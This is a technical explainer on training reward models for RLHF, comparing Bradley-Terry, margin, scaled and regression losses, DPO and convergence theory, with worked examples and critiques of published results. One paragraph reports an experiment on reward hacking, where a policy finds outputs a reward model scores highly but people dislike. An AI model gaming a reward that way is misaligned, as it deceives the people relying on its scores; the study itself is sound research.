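Labeling errors have a disproportionate effect on training because the loss gives the most weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability. When the better response already leads by a score gap of 3, the gradient from a wrong label is about twenty times as large as the gradient from a right one. One remedy is to use the soft-label formula for ordinary comparisons too. With a target of 0.9 instead of 1, training widens the gap only until it reaches ln 9, or about 2.2, and narrows any larger gap. However, this limits the model's confidence on every pair, including those on which all sensible labelers would agree.

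Targets can also vary from pair to pair. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes how to estimate them without new labels, by training several reward models on the same data and measuring how strongly they favor one response on average. When a language model provides the labels instead of a person, the preference probability may be available directly. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) cites work by Lee and colleagues that uses these probabilities as the targets.

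For comparisons in which a rater marked every response as bad, Sparrow's phantom candidate, with its fixed score of 0, gives the loss

L = −log [ 1 / (1 + Σ_j e^(r_j)) ] = log(1 + Σ_j e^(r_j))

and its derivative with respect to each score r_i is e^(r_i) / (1 + Σ_j e^(r_j)). This is always positive, so minimizing the loss lowers every score at once. Two responses that both start at 0 each get a downward push of one third.

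Sparrow's developers also worried about off-topic answers. The candidates for a prompt usually all address it, so the training data may contain few off-topic responses, and the reward model could give a high score to a fluent answer to some other question. To prevent this, they added a distractor to each comparison, a response taken at random from a different conversation, which should always lose. The distractors required no extra labeling.

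### Strength of preference

Many labeling forms ask how much better the preferred response is. The basic loss ignores the answer, and so did OpenAI's training for WebGPT, which used only "better", "worse" and "equally good". *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its earlier open models, puts the information back in through a margin m that the gap should exceed:

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

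In the larger of the two sets of margins Meta tested, the margin m is 3 when the annotator marked the chosen response as significantly better, 2 for better, 1 for slightly better, and 0 for negligibly better or unsure. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* gives a version of the loss that multiplies m by an adjustable coefficient. A developer who has a rating for each response can use the difference between the ratings as the margin. In Lambert's example, responses rated 5 and 2 get a margin of 3.

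At a gap of 1.2, the ordinary gradient weight is 0.23. A margin of 1 raises it to 0.45, and a margin of 3 raises it to 0.86, because subtracting 3 from the gap leaves -1.8, as if the chosen response were behind by 1.8. Training therefore keeps widening the gap on strongly preferred pairs long after the gradient from the basic loss would have become small.

With a margin, the gap between scores no longer equals the log-odds. In the example where labelers prefer the first summary 77 to 23, if all 100 mark their choice as slightly better, for a margin of 1, training settles on a gap of about 1.9 instead of 1.2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1.9 would mean that 87% of people prefer the first summary. Meta observed that the margin moved scores toward the extremes, and later dropped it for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the data grew.

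The scaled loss, which Nvidia researchers proposed in 2024, uses the strength as a multiplier instead:

L = −s × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The weight s might be 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a clear one and 3 for a strong one. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by s, as if the comparison appeared s times in the data. When everyone expresses the same strength of preference, the fitted score gap still equals the log-odds of the preference, so the scaled loss changes the meaning of the scores less than the margin loss does.

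Scaling the loss by preference strength can reverse the order of two responses. If 60% of labelers slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, the basic loss puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The scaled loss counts each strong preference three times, so it puts B ahead by ln(1.2/0.6), or 0.69. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the score is for. B may well be the better response to show people, but the model would wrongly predict that most of them would pick it.

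*Skywork-Reward* (2024), a report on a family of open reward models, lists several other losses meant to widen the gap. The simplest is the hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), whose gradient has a constant size until the gap Δ reaches m and is zero after that. This keeps gaps on memorized pairs from growing endlessly, but the scores no longer correspond to probabilities. *Skywork-Reward* tried these alternatives, then used the standard Bradley-Terry form for its own loss. Measuring how much the margin and the scaled loss improve accuracy requires experiments that compare them with training on ratings.

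### Keeping the scores near zero

Comparisons don't determine what constant is added to all of a prompt's scores, so a reward model's scores can drift away from zero during training. Drift matters because large networks are often trained with low-precision numbers. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, which Sparrow's developers used, numbers near 100 are spaced 0.5 apart. Scores of 101.5 and 100.3 would be stored as 101.5 and 100.5, which shrinks the gap from 1.2 to 1.0. Large scores can also disrupt the later reinforcement learning, which needs rewards on a manageable scale.

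Ouyang and colleagues corrected the level once, after training, in the same way as Stiennon and colleagues. A penalty like Sparrow's keeps the scores near zero during training instead. For one pair it takes the form

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + β (r_chosen + r_rejected)²

where β is a small positive number. The derivative of the penalty is 2β(r_chosen + r_rejected) for both scores, so it moves them together and leaves the gap alone. At scores of 101.5 and 100.3 and a β of 0.01, it pulls each score down with a force of about 4, many times the 0.23 from the comparison. At 0.6 and −0.6 it vanishes, and the gap is still 1.2.

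Penalizing the squares separately, as r_chosen² + r_rejected², would also keep scores small, but it would shrink the gap between them and make the model underestimate how strongly people prefer one response. In Sparrow, the sum of scores also includes the distractor's. Since the distractor should score far below the others, the real candidates tend to score somewhat above zero.

### The same loss without a reward model

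Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy has a known ideal result: a policy π that multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + c(x), where c(x) comes from the rescaling and depends only on the prompt. A constant of that kind cancels in every comparison, so it drops out of the loss:

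L = −log σ( β log[π(y_chosen | x) / π_ref(y_chosen | x)] − β log[π(y_rejected | x) / π_ref(y_rejected | x)] )

The policy's log-probability ratio, multiplied by β, replaces the scalar head's output, and the gradient weight works the same way. With β at 0.1, a gap of 1.2 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 12, which means that training has shifted the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 160,000. If that shift came entirely from raising the probability of a 40-token summary, each token's probability would rise by an average factor of only 1.35.

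### Settings in practice

Reward models are usually trained for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, according to Lambert's textbook, which appeared in print in 2026. Askell and colleagues already did this in 2021 with summarization comparisons. They used batches of 32 pairs, texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and a learning rate (which sets the size of each parameter update) of 1% of the rate used in language-model pretraining. One pass is a sensible default, but they made four passes over a set of ethics tasks because that improved the results.

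Sparrow's developers also made one pass through the training data, in batches of eight. They raised the learning rate gradually at first, then lowered it to a tenth of its peak. To save memory, they trained only the top 16 of the network's 80 layers, so the reward models could share the 64 frozen layers with the policy.

A larger reward model is not always worth training. Ouyang and colleagues chose one with 6 billion parameters partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable. In OpenAI's WebGPT experiments, which used about 16,000 training comparisons, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling its parameters raised it by about 0.4. At that scale, collecting more comparisons was the better choice if a developer could afford the labeling.

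Lambert writes that many popular projects have modified the loss but that no modification has become standard practice. His three-line implementation scores the chosen responses, scores the rejected ones, and averages −log σ of the difference.

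## How is a reward model fitted to ratings, and does that work better?

A developer who has ratings instead of comparisons can keep the same network and scalar head and change only the target, training the score to match the grade that people gave each response rather than to exceed a competing response's score. Whether this works better is hard to test, because most datasets contain only one kind of label. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia collected both kinds for the same responses and found almost no difference in accuracy between the best version of each method. Training on ratings first and comparisons second was slightly more accurate than training on either alone.

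### Squared error

If people gave a response the grade g, the usual loss is the squared error

L = (r − g)²

The squared error (r − g)² between a score r and a grade g has derivative 2(r − g) with respect to the score, so training corrects each score in proportion to its error. Suppose three raters grade the better beach summary 4, 3 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. At a score of 3.33, the grade of 4 pushes the score up with a strength of 1.33, and the two grades of 3 each push it down with a strength of 0.67. These pushes cancel, so the score settles at the mean grade.

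This is maximum likelihood again, assuming that ratings differ from the true value by normally distributed errors with constant variance. It also treats the grades as evenly spaced. On Nvidia's helpfulness scale, where 0 means not helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful, the step from 0 to 1 may matter more or less than the step from 3 to 4.

Ratings fix the constant that comparisons leave free, because adding 100 to every score would now produce a very large loss. Training on ratings also doesn't keep widening the score gap on memorized pairs, because the squared error is zero when a score matches its rating and grows if the score moves past it. That may be why Wang and colleagues could make two passes over their ratings, while their Bradley-Terry models overfitted after one pass over the comparisons.

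Unlike in a Bradley-Terry model, a difference between two regression scores doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of preference. If 95% of people prefer responses of grade 4 to responses of grade 3, the log-odds are 2.9, but the regression scores differ by 1. A developer who wants probabilities from a regression model has to use comparisons to estimate how score differences convert to probabilities.

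### Several attributes, one reward

Ratings can cover more than overall quality. In HelpSteer2, the Nvidia dataset that supplied the ratings for this experiment, annotators graded each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The regression model then has five scalar outputs in place of one, and the loss adds up their squared errors:

L = Σ_k (r_k − g_k)²

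Reinforcement learning still needs a single number, so the developer must choose a rule for combining the five, usually a weighted sum. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose response A scores 3.0 on helpfulness and 1.0 on verbosity, and response B scores 3.2 on helpfulness and 3.0 on verbosity. A plain average ranks B higher, 3.1 to 2.0. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and −0.2 on verbosity, A ranks higher, 2.8 to 2.6.

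Wang and colleagues chose the weights for their five attributes by trying every combination from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million in all, and keeping the one that did best on RewardBench. Even so, the five-attribute model scored 92.4%, while a model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0%. One of the combinations gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and everything else 0, so bad weights can't explain the gap. Either training on the other four attributes slightly hurt the network's helpfulness score, or the difference is noise.

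Learning the weights is more flexible. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the Bradley-Terry loss to train a gating network, a small add-on that sets the weight of each attribute. Such a model learns the attribute scores from human ratings and the weights from human comparisons.

### A probability for each grade

A regression model gives the same score to a response that every rater graded 2 and to one that half of them graded 0 and half graded 4. A model can preserve the difference by outputting a probability for each grade. The simplest loss is then the negative log of the probability the model gave to the actual grade, the same loss that language models use for the next word. This loss ignores the order of the grades, so when the actual grade is 4, a confident prediction of 3 is penalized as much as a confident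 prediction of 0.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the order of the grades. Its language model takes one response and a set of criteria as input. The probabilities it assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as the next token become the distribution over grades, so no new head is needed. The score is the average of the grades, weighted by their probabilities.

Despite the grades, this model learns from comparisons. The predicted probability that people prefer the first response is the chance that a grade drawn from its distribution exceeds a grade drawn from the other's:

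P(A preferred to B) = Σ_i p_A(i) × [p_B(1) + … + p_B(i − 1)]

Suppose A has a 60% chance of being graded 7 and a 40% chance of being graded 5, and B is equally likely to be graded 6 or 4. A grade of 7 always wins and a grade of 5 wins half the time, so the probability that A beats B is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Their scores are their mean grades, 6.2 for A and 5.0 for B. Equal grades count as a win for neither side, so the probabilities of A beating B and of B beating A can add up to less than 1.

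The loss depends only on the order of the grades, not on what they mean. If a 7 from this model means a good response, that is mostly because the language model had already learned roughly what a 7 out of 9 means. It apparently had, since a 32-billion-parameter version generally gave scores above 5 to 100 responses that experts had picked as good and below 5 to 100 that they had picked as bad.

To fix the meaning of the grades more firmly, the developers labeled the training responses "good", "normal" or "bad". They first rewarded the model only for grading good responses 7 to 9, normal ones 4 to 6 and bad ones 1 to 3. But when a good response was compared with a bad one, every grade in the right range earned the same reward, so training did not favor a 9 over a 7. They therefore extended the rewarded combinations of grades beyond the two ranges, so that training again pushed the grades of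 the two responses apart. In the test with 100 good and 100 bad responses, this version moved the scores into the ranges 1 to 3 and 7 to 9.

It is less clear how much accuracy this adds. When the developers replaced their loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter base model, results fell by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. In a role-playing test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the overall scores were 63.5% for Bradley-Terry, 64.2% for Bradley-Terry with a margin, 64.3% for the grade distribution, and 65.4% for the distribution with quality labels added. The distribution alone therefore beat the margin version by only 0.1 points, and the quality labels added another 1.1. On general data, where an AI system made the quality labels and people only lightly corrected them, adding the labels slightly lowered the average over four benchmarks at three of the four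 model sizes.

The quality labels helped calibration more clearly. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. But the published comparison doesn't include a Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't show whether grade distributions are better calibrated than ordinary log-odds.

### What each kind of label loses

One of the examples in the guidelines for Wang and colleagues' annotators asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response says 8 pm and the other 10 pm. The right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. A plain comparison would declare a winner, and the reward model would learn that one of these answers is better without learning that both are useless. Ratings would give both a low grade. (Nvidia's form had an option for marking both responses as invalid, and Wang and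 colleagues excluded those judgments from the comparison data.)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep-learning theory, argues that developers should judge a model fitted to comparisons by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, and should not treat a raw score as an absolute measure of value.

Ratings lose small differences, since two responses can both deserve a 3 even though everyone would choose the first. Ratings also depend on how strict each rater is. If a strict rater grades one response and a lenient rater grades the other, the worse response may get the higher grade. In a comparison, the same person judges both responses, so their strictness doesn't affect which one they choose.

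Wang and colleagues measured how often annotators prefer one of two equally rated responses. About 27% of their pairs had equal helpfulness ratings, and in 45.5% of those, the annotators' combined comparison favored one response. These cases make up roughly 12% of all pairs.

The 45.5% is less impressive than it sounds. The form had no option for a tie, three to five people judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues averaged only the three most similar answers. If annotators had no preference and tossed a coin to decide which response to call "slightly better", this procedure would still produce a preference in 25% of pairs with three annotators, 62.5% with four, and 100% with five, since at least three of five coins must match. The figure is well above chance only if most pairs had just three annotators.

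Training experiments provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues took their helpfulness regression model, which scored 93.0%, and trained it further on comparisons. It scored 92.9% with comparisons derived from the ratings and 93.7% with the annotators' own comparisons. The annotators' comparisons therefore probably contained information that the ratings had missed.

### The same responses with both labels

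HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Annotators first gave each response its five ratings, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. Wang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs on which even the three most similar judgments were far apart, and another 22% on which the average preference was near zero. They used 6,766 of the remaining 7,118 pairs for training and 352 for validation. The filtering raised the annotators' agreement (quadratic-weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.49 to 0.88, though much of that rise is automatic because the filter removes pairs on which they disagreed.

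All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Besides plain Bradley-Terry, Wang and colleagues tried the margin loss and their own scaled loss, which both use the strength of the preference. RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs in four categories, and the overall score is the average of the category scores.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
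| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
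| Helpfulness regression, then margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with weight extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

Weight extrapolation, in the last row, moves the network's parameters further in the direction they changed between the regression model and the final model. It needs no more training. The resulting model had the highest score on the public RewardBench leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

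Training in the opposite order, on comparisons first and ratings second, gave only 92.2%. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because a Bradley-Terry model's scores can lie far outside the range from 0 to 4, so regression training starts with huge errors.

They also trained generative models that read both responses and wrote a justification before naming the better one. These scored between 86.1% and 88.4%, while a version that named the better response without a justification scored 90.0%. With fewer than 7,000 examples, training on people's written reasons seems to have lowered the scores.

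They conclude that the format of the labels "does not matter too much", as long as training makes full use of the information in them. For comparisons, this means modelling the strength of the preference.

### How strong is the evidence?

The first half of that conclusion looks right. The best regression model beat the best purely Bradley-Terry model by 0.3 points. Even if you treat RewardBench as a random sample of possible tests, a score of 93% on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about half a point, and scores would also vary between training runs. A large advantage for either format would probably have shown up, but a one-point difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

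The two methods also got different amounts of training. The regression models were trained on about 20,000 responses for two passes, and the Bradley-Terry models on about 13,500 for one pass, which took a third as much compute. Wang and colleagues had reasons for both decisions, but the experiment is more a comparison of two good training setups than of two kinds of label.

Other choices affected the results more than the label format did. Keeping the pairs with widely scattered judgments lowered the 93.7% recipe's score to 92.7%, and using all the annotations instead of the three most similar lowered it further to 92.3%. The base model mattered even more. An earlier Nvidia regression model, which used the same ratings but started from Llama 3 70B, scored 88.8%, compared with 92.4% for the five-attribute model in the table.

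Choosing models and settings by their test-set scores makes small gaps even harder to interpret. For each training run, Wang and colleagues tested up to four saved versions of the model on RewardBench and reported the best. They also tried 28 extrapolation factors before settling on 1.52, and this search probably accounts for part of the final 0.4 points. They later learned that 42 of their prompts overlapped with RewardBench prompts, mostly in harmless ways such as a shared opening phrase. Removing these lowered the 93.7% score to 93.3%. They fairly describe this as not very different, but the change is larger than the gap between regression and scaled Bradley-Terry.

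The claim about preference strength has weaker support. The margin loss also uses strength, but it scored the same as the plain loss. So the evidence favors only one way of using strength, scaling the loss, and only by 1.2 points on one benchmark. When Wang and colleagues trained policies directly with DPO, the advantage almost disappeared. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, with error margins of nearly three points. All three scored below the starting model's 55.7%.

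The policy experiments give some support to collecting comparisons directly. With plain DPO, the policy trained on comparisons derived from the ratings scored 47.7% on Arena Hard, while the one trained on the annotators' own comparisons scored 52.8%. However, Wang and colleagues did not train one policy with their best regression model and another with their best Bradley-Terry model under equal conditions, which would be the most useful test for a developer choosing between them.

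RewardBench itself is another limitation. GPT-4 chose the "correct" answers in some subsets of its Chat-Hard category. On those subsets, Wang and colleagues' best model was 11 to 19 points behind Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a Bradley-Terry model whose training data included GPT-4 judgments. On the subsets with human labels, it was at most 2.2 points behind. A high RewardBench score also may not carry over to other tests. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* collects scores showing that the Skywork model beats Nvidia's much larger regression model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by 1.8 points on RewardBench but loses to it by 2.7, 4.2 and 9.7 points on three other measures.

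The ratings in this experiment were unusually similar to comparisons. The same annotators graded both responses side by side, and the difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference. Ratings from people who see one response at a time might be less useful for ranking.

Zhang and colleagues ran their own small test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4 ratings. Their Bradley-Terry model, trained on comparisons derived from the ratings, scored 52.9% on RewardBench, and their regression model scored 50.0%. Guessing would score 50%, so this comparison provides almost no evidence about which method is better.

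### Training on both kinds of labels at once

Zhang and colleagues' main proposal is to learn from ratings and comparisons simultaneously. One network reads the response, and two heads share its last hidden state. The first outputs a Bradley-Terry score, and the second outputs a score for each attribute. The loss is the sum of the two ordinary losses:

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + Σ_k (r_k − g_k)²

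The comparisons and the ratings can come from different prompts and responses, because each example needs to train only one head. Training either head also updates the shared network. After training, the developer can use the Bradley-Terry score, the average of the attribute scores, or the average of both, though the last option mixes units by adding log-odds to grades.

They tested the design on two small language models, with 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons from a collection called Unified-Feedback and ratings from either HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback. These are the RewardBench scores:

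| Base model and data | Comparisons only | Joint model, Bradley-Terry score | Ratings only | Joint model, average of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

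Both heads improved in every case, by 3.5 to 13.9 points. But the joint model had more data, because it was trained on both datasets and the others on one each. Zhang and colleagues took the figures for training on comparisons alone from an earlier paper, so the training may have differed in other ways too. Only the experiments in which they derived the comparisons from the ratings control for data. In those, joint training raised the attribute average from 50.0% to 56.3% on UltraFeedback and from 51.3% to 56.8% on HelpSteer2. These gains suggest that the second loss helps even without new labels, although all four models still scored poorly.

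The paper's abstract says that the method enables a 7B model "to outperform a 70B baseline"; the scores are 89.0% and 88.8%. The 70B model is Nvidia's earlier regression model, trained on HelpSteer2 alone, while the 7B model also had 40,000 comparisons and a gating network. The gating network seems to be the main reason for the 7B model's high score, since the same base model and datasets gave 79.9% with a plain average of the attributes.

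Zhang and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that the reward model scores highly but people would not like. They trained policies against several reward models and measured the true quality of the responses with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. When the policy's prompts came from the same collection as the comparisons, the plain Bradley-Terry model's scores kept rising while the measured quality rose slowly and then fell. With the joint model, measured quality kept rising. GPT-4o compared the two policies' responses to 500 prompts and preferred those from the policy trained on the joint model in 76% of cases with the smaller dataset and 71% with the larger.

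They also trained the two models separately and averaged their scores. When they used this average to pick the best of many responses from Gemma 2B, it did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone because the regression model was weak. So if you have only a small set of ratings, it's probably better to use them to train a shared network than a second reward model.

### What the error bound proves

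Zhang and colleagues support the design with a bound that connects squared error to preference probabilities. Let g be a response's true score on the log-odds scale and r the model's score. The logistic function σ is never steeper than 1/4, so an error in the score gap changes the predicted probability by at most a quarter as much. From this they conclude that

average error in the preference probability ≤ ¼ × √(2 × MSE)

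where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. For an MSE of 0.64, the bound is 0.28, so the predicted probabilities are off by at most 28 percentage points on average.

The 2 under the square root is valid if the errors on the two responses are unrelated or tend to go in the same direction. Without that assumption, it has to be a 4. For example, if the model scores one response 0.8 too high and the other 0.8 too low, the gap is off by 1.6, and the probability can be off by almost 40 percentage points.

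More importantly, the bound only guarantees that accurate scores give accurate preference probabilities, not the reverse. If a Bradley-Terry model's scores are all exactly 100 too high, its squared error is enormous but its predicted probabilities are perfect. The bound also doesn't guarantee good rankings, because when people are nearly evenly split between two responses, a tiny error can put the wrong one first.

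It also doesn't show that fitting ratings gives correct preference probabilities, because the true scores in the bound are log-odds and grades from 0 to 4 are not. A regression model could reproduce every grade exactly and still predict a 73% chance that the response graded one point higher is preferred, when the real figure is 95%. For the attribute scores, Zhang and colleagues prove only that a small squared error in the grades keeps the error in the difference between two grades small.

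By a further theorem, joint training gives both heads a lower squared error than separate training. The proof treats both losses as squared errors with normally distributed noise. It assumes that one true set of network parameters explains both kinds of labels, that training finds the maximum-likelihood estimate, and that there is plenty of data. Under these assumptions, a second set of labels adds information about the shared parameters and makes their estimates more precise.

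The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where the two kinds of labels push the network's weights in different directions and the network is too small to fit both. Wang and colleagues' regression models may be a mild example, since training on four attributes in addition to helpfulness lowered the score from 93.0% to 92.4%.

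## Does the Bradley-Terry model have to be true for its scores to be useful?

The Bradley-Terry model suits players who meet often, but most responses are compared only once. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ask why it works for responses at all. On Chatbot Arena, 130 language models had played more than 1.7 million matches, about 26,000 each. A typical preference dataset has only half as many comparisons as responses. Estimating a separate score for each of N players from random matches takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For 80,000 responses, that is about 900,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors, but the dataset would have only 40,000.

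Part of the answer is that a reward model learns one function of the text. Statisticians have used this approach since 1973, when Springall modelled a player's score as a weighted sum of known features. Sun and colleagues prove that the approach also works for a neural network, under certain assumptions, and argue that developers don't need the Bradley-Terry loss.

### What the convergence proof assumes

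The theorem says that with enough comparisons, a network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss predicts preference probabilities almost perfectly, and so recovers the true score differences. It needs several assumptions:

- Every response has one true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. This makes the Bradley-Terry formula true.
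- The true score is a smooth function of the response's embedding, a fixed list of d numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and response.
- Few comparisons are so lopsided that nearly everyone would choose the same side.
- The network is sparse, grows with the data at a suitable rate, and ends training close to the lowest possible loss.

Apart from slower-changing factors, the error then shrinks with the number of comparisons n in proportion to

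n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d))

where β measures the smoothness of the score function and α, between 0 and 1, how rare lopsided comparisons are. The d in the denominator is a serious problem. Sun and colleagues' experiments used embeddings from the language model Gemma 2B, which have 2,048 numbers. With β = 2 and α = 1, the exponent is −1/513, so halving this part of the error would take 2^513 times as much data. If only ten features mattered, it would take about 11 times as much.

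The theorem shows that sparse comparisons can be enough in principle, but it can't explain why tens of thousands are enough in practice. I suspect human preferences depend on far fewer than 2,048 features. The theorem also treats the embedding as fixed, whereas most developers train the network that produces it.

The proof implies that comparing responses of similar quality helps in learning the size of score gaps. This is because a small error in a predicted probability p becomes an error in the score gap about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. That factor is 4 when people are evenly split and 101 when 99% agree.

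### Is the right order enough?

Since the theorem assumes that Bradley-Terry is true, it can't tell us what happens when it isn't. Sun and colleagues' other argument is more relevant here. If you only want to pick the best of several responses, you don't need log-odds. You need order consistency, which means that whenever one response has a higher true score than another, it also has a higher learned score:

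(r̂_1 − r̂_2) × (r_1 − r_2) > 0

Here r is the true score and r̂ is the learned one. Scores of 1.5, 0.3 and 0 could become 10, 9 and −50 without changing which response wins.

Noisy labels don't rule out a correct ordering. If annotators get every pair right more often than not, then with unlimited data the model that best predicts their labels also orders every pair correctly. Sun and colleagues prove a bound for imperfect models, but it is too weak to be reassuring. For a model that matches 99% of the labels, the most it guarantees is that 60% of pairs are in the right order, and it requires annotators who are at least 97% accurate. Adding the two error rates, 1% for the model and at most 3% for the annotators, already guarantees 96%. Neither figure applies to annotators who agree with each other 73% of the time, because no reward model matches 99% of their labels.

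Their alternative to Bradley-Terry is a plain classifier. It looks at one response at a time and predicts whether that response won or lost its comparison. With the usual classification loss, a comparison contributes

L = −log σ(s_winner) − log σ(−s_loser)

where s is the classifier's output before σ turns it into a probability. The developer then uses s as the reward. Because the two terms are separate, the program doesn't have to process responses in pairs, and any standard classifier will do, including one built from decision trees.

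The classifier's score is the log-odds that a response beats a randomly chosen opponent. Suppose a response has a Bradley-Terry score of 2, and half of its possible opponents score 2 and the other half −2. It beats the equally scored opponents 50% of the time and the lower-scored ones 98%. Its average win rate is 74%, so its classifier score is 1.05.

Sun and colleagues prove that the classifier's score is never below the Bradley-Terry score minus a constant, but this bound alone doesn't ensure that the classifier ranks responses correctly. The ranking is correct if all responses to a prompt are compared with the same mix of opponents, because better responses then win more often. But suppose a response that scores 2 is always compared with opponents that score 3, while one that scores 0 is always compared with opponents that score −1. The better response wins 27% of its comparisons and the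 worse one 73%, so the classifier ranks them in the wrong order. Bradley-Terry can avoid this because it takes the opponent's score into account. The classifier is therefore safest when both responses in each pair are random samples from the same policy.

### Twelve thousand simulated runs

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. They generated responses to prompts from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, using six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning). They varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000, tested six levels of label noise and three ways of choosing pairs, and repeated each setup with five random seeds.

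Sun and colleagues simulated the annotators with an existing open reward model, which gave every response a "golden" score. They then labeled each pair correctly with probability σ(β × gap), where the gap is between the pair's golden scores and β now stands for the annotators' skill. Across the six noise levels, between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. Each reward model they trained was a small network or a set of decision trees on top of fixed Gemma 2B embeddings, so one run took less than half an hour on a single processor core. To test a reward model, they had it choose the best of 500 responses to each of about 2,300 new prompts and measured how much the golden score improved.

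The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry at the standard noise level, for every amount of data, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels are probably noisier than that, because on the simplest assumptions about 16% of the labels from Ouyang and colleagues' labelers go against the majority.

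The simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, since σ(β × gap) is that formula with all scores multiplied by β. So the classifiers did better even though the Bradley-Terry model was true of these annotators. One possible reason is that wrong labels affect classifiers less strongly. At a gap of 3, a wrong label pulls about twenty times as hard as a right one on a Bradley-Terry model, but only about 4.5 times as hard on a classifier with scores of 1.5 and −1.5.

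I wouldn't replace the standard loss on this evidence. The experiments didn't include human annotators or reward models in which the whole language model is trained, and choosing the best of 500 responses tests only how well the scores order them.

Sun and colleagues also let the simulated annotators compare responses to different prompts. This improved the reward models, especially when the two responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Responses to different prompts tend to be further apart in score, so the annotators mislabeled fewer pairs. This result is in tension with the earlier advice to compare similar responses, since lopsided pairs reveal little about the size of a gap. When same-prompt pairs consisted of the best and worst of ten responses, comparing across prompts helped little.

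People may not be able to compare responses to different prompts in this way. The golden model scores a summary of the beach post and an answer about tax law on one scale, but a person might have no idea which is "better". The model's comparison may not mean much either, because comparisons within prompts leave the level of each prompt's scores arbitrary.

### Two groups that each follow the model

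Sun and colleagues' first assumption is that annotators disagree only because of random biases around a shared true score, but real annotators may want different things.

Take three summaries of the beach post. A mentions the first date and the young man's nerves, B mentions only the first date, and C mentions neither. Half of the annotators care only about the nerves, so for them A is 4 ahead of B, and B and C are equal. The other half care only about the first date, so for them A and B are equal, and B is 4 ahead of C. Both groups follow Bradley-Terry perfectly. The pooled data don't:

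| Comparison | Nerves group | First-date group | Pooled | Pooled log-odds | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 98% | 50% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.32 (79%) |
| B over C | 50% | 98% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.32 (79%) |
| A over C | 98% | 98% | 98% | 4.0 | 2.64 (93%) |

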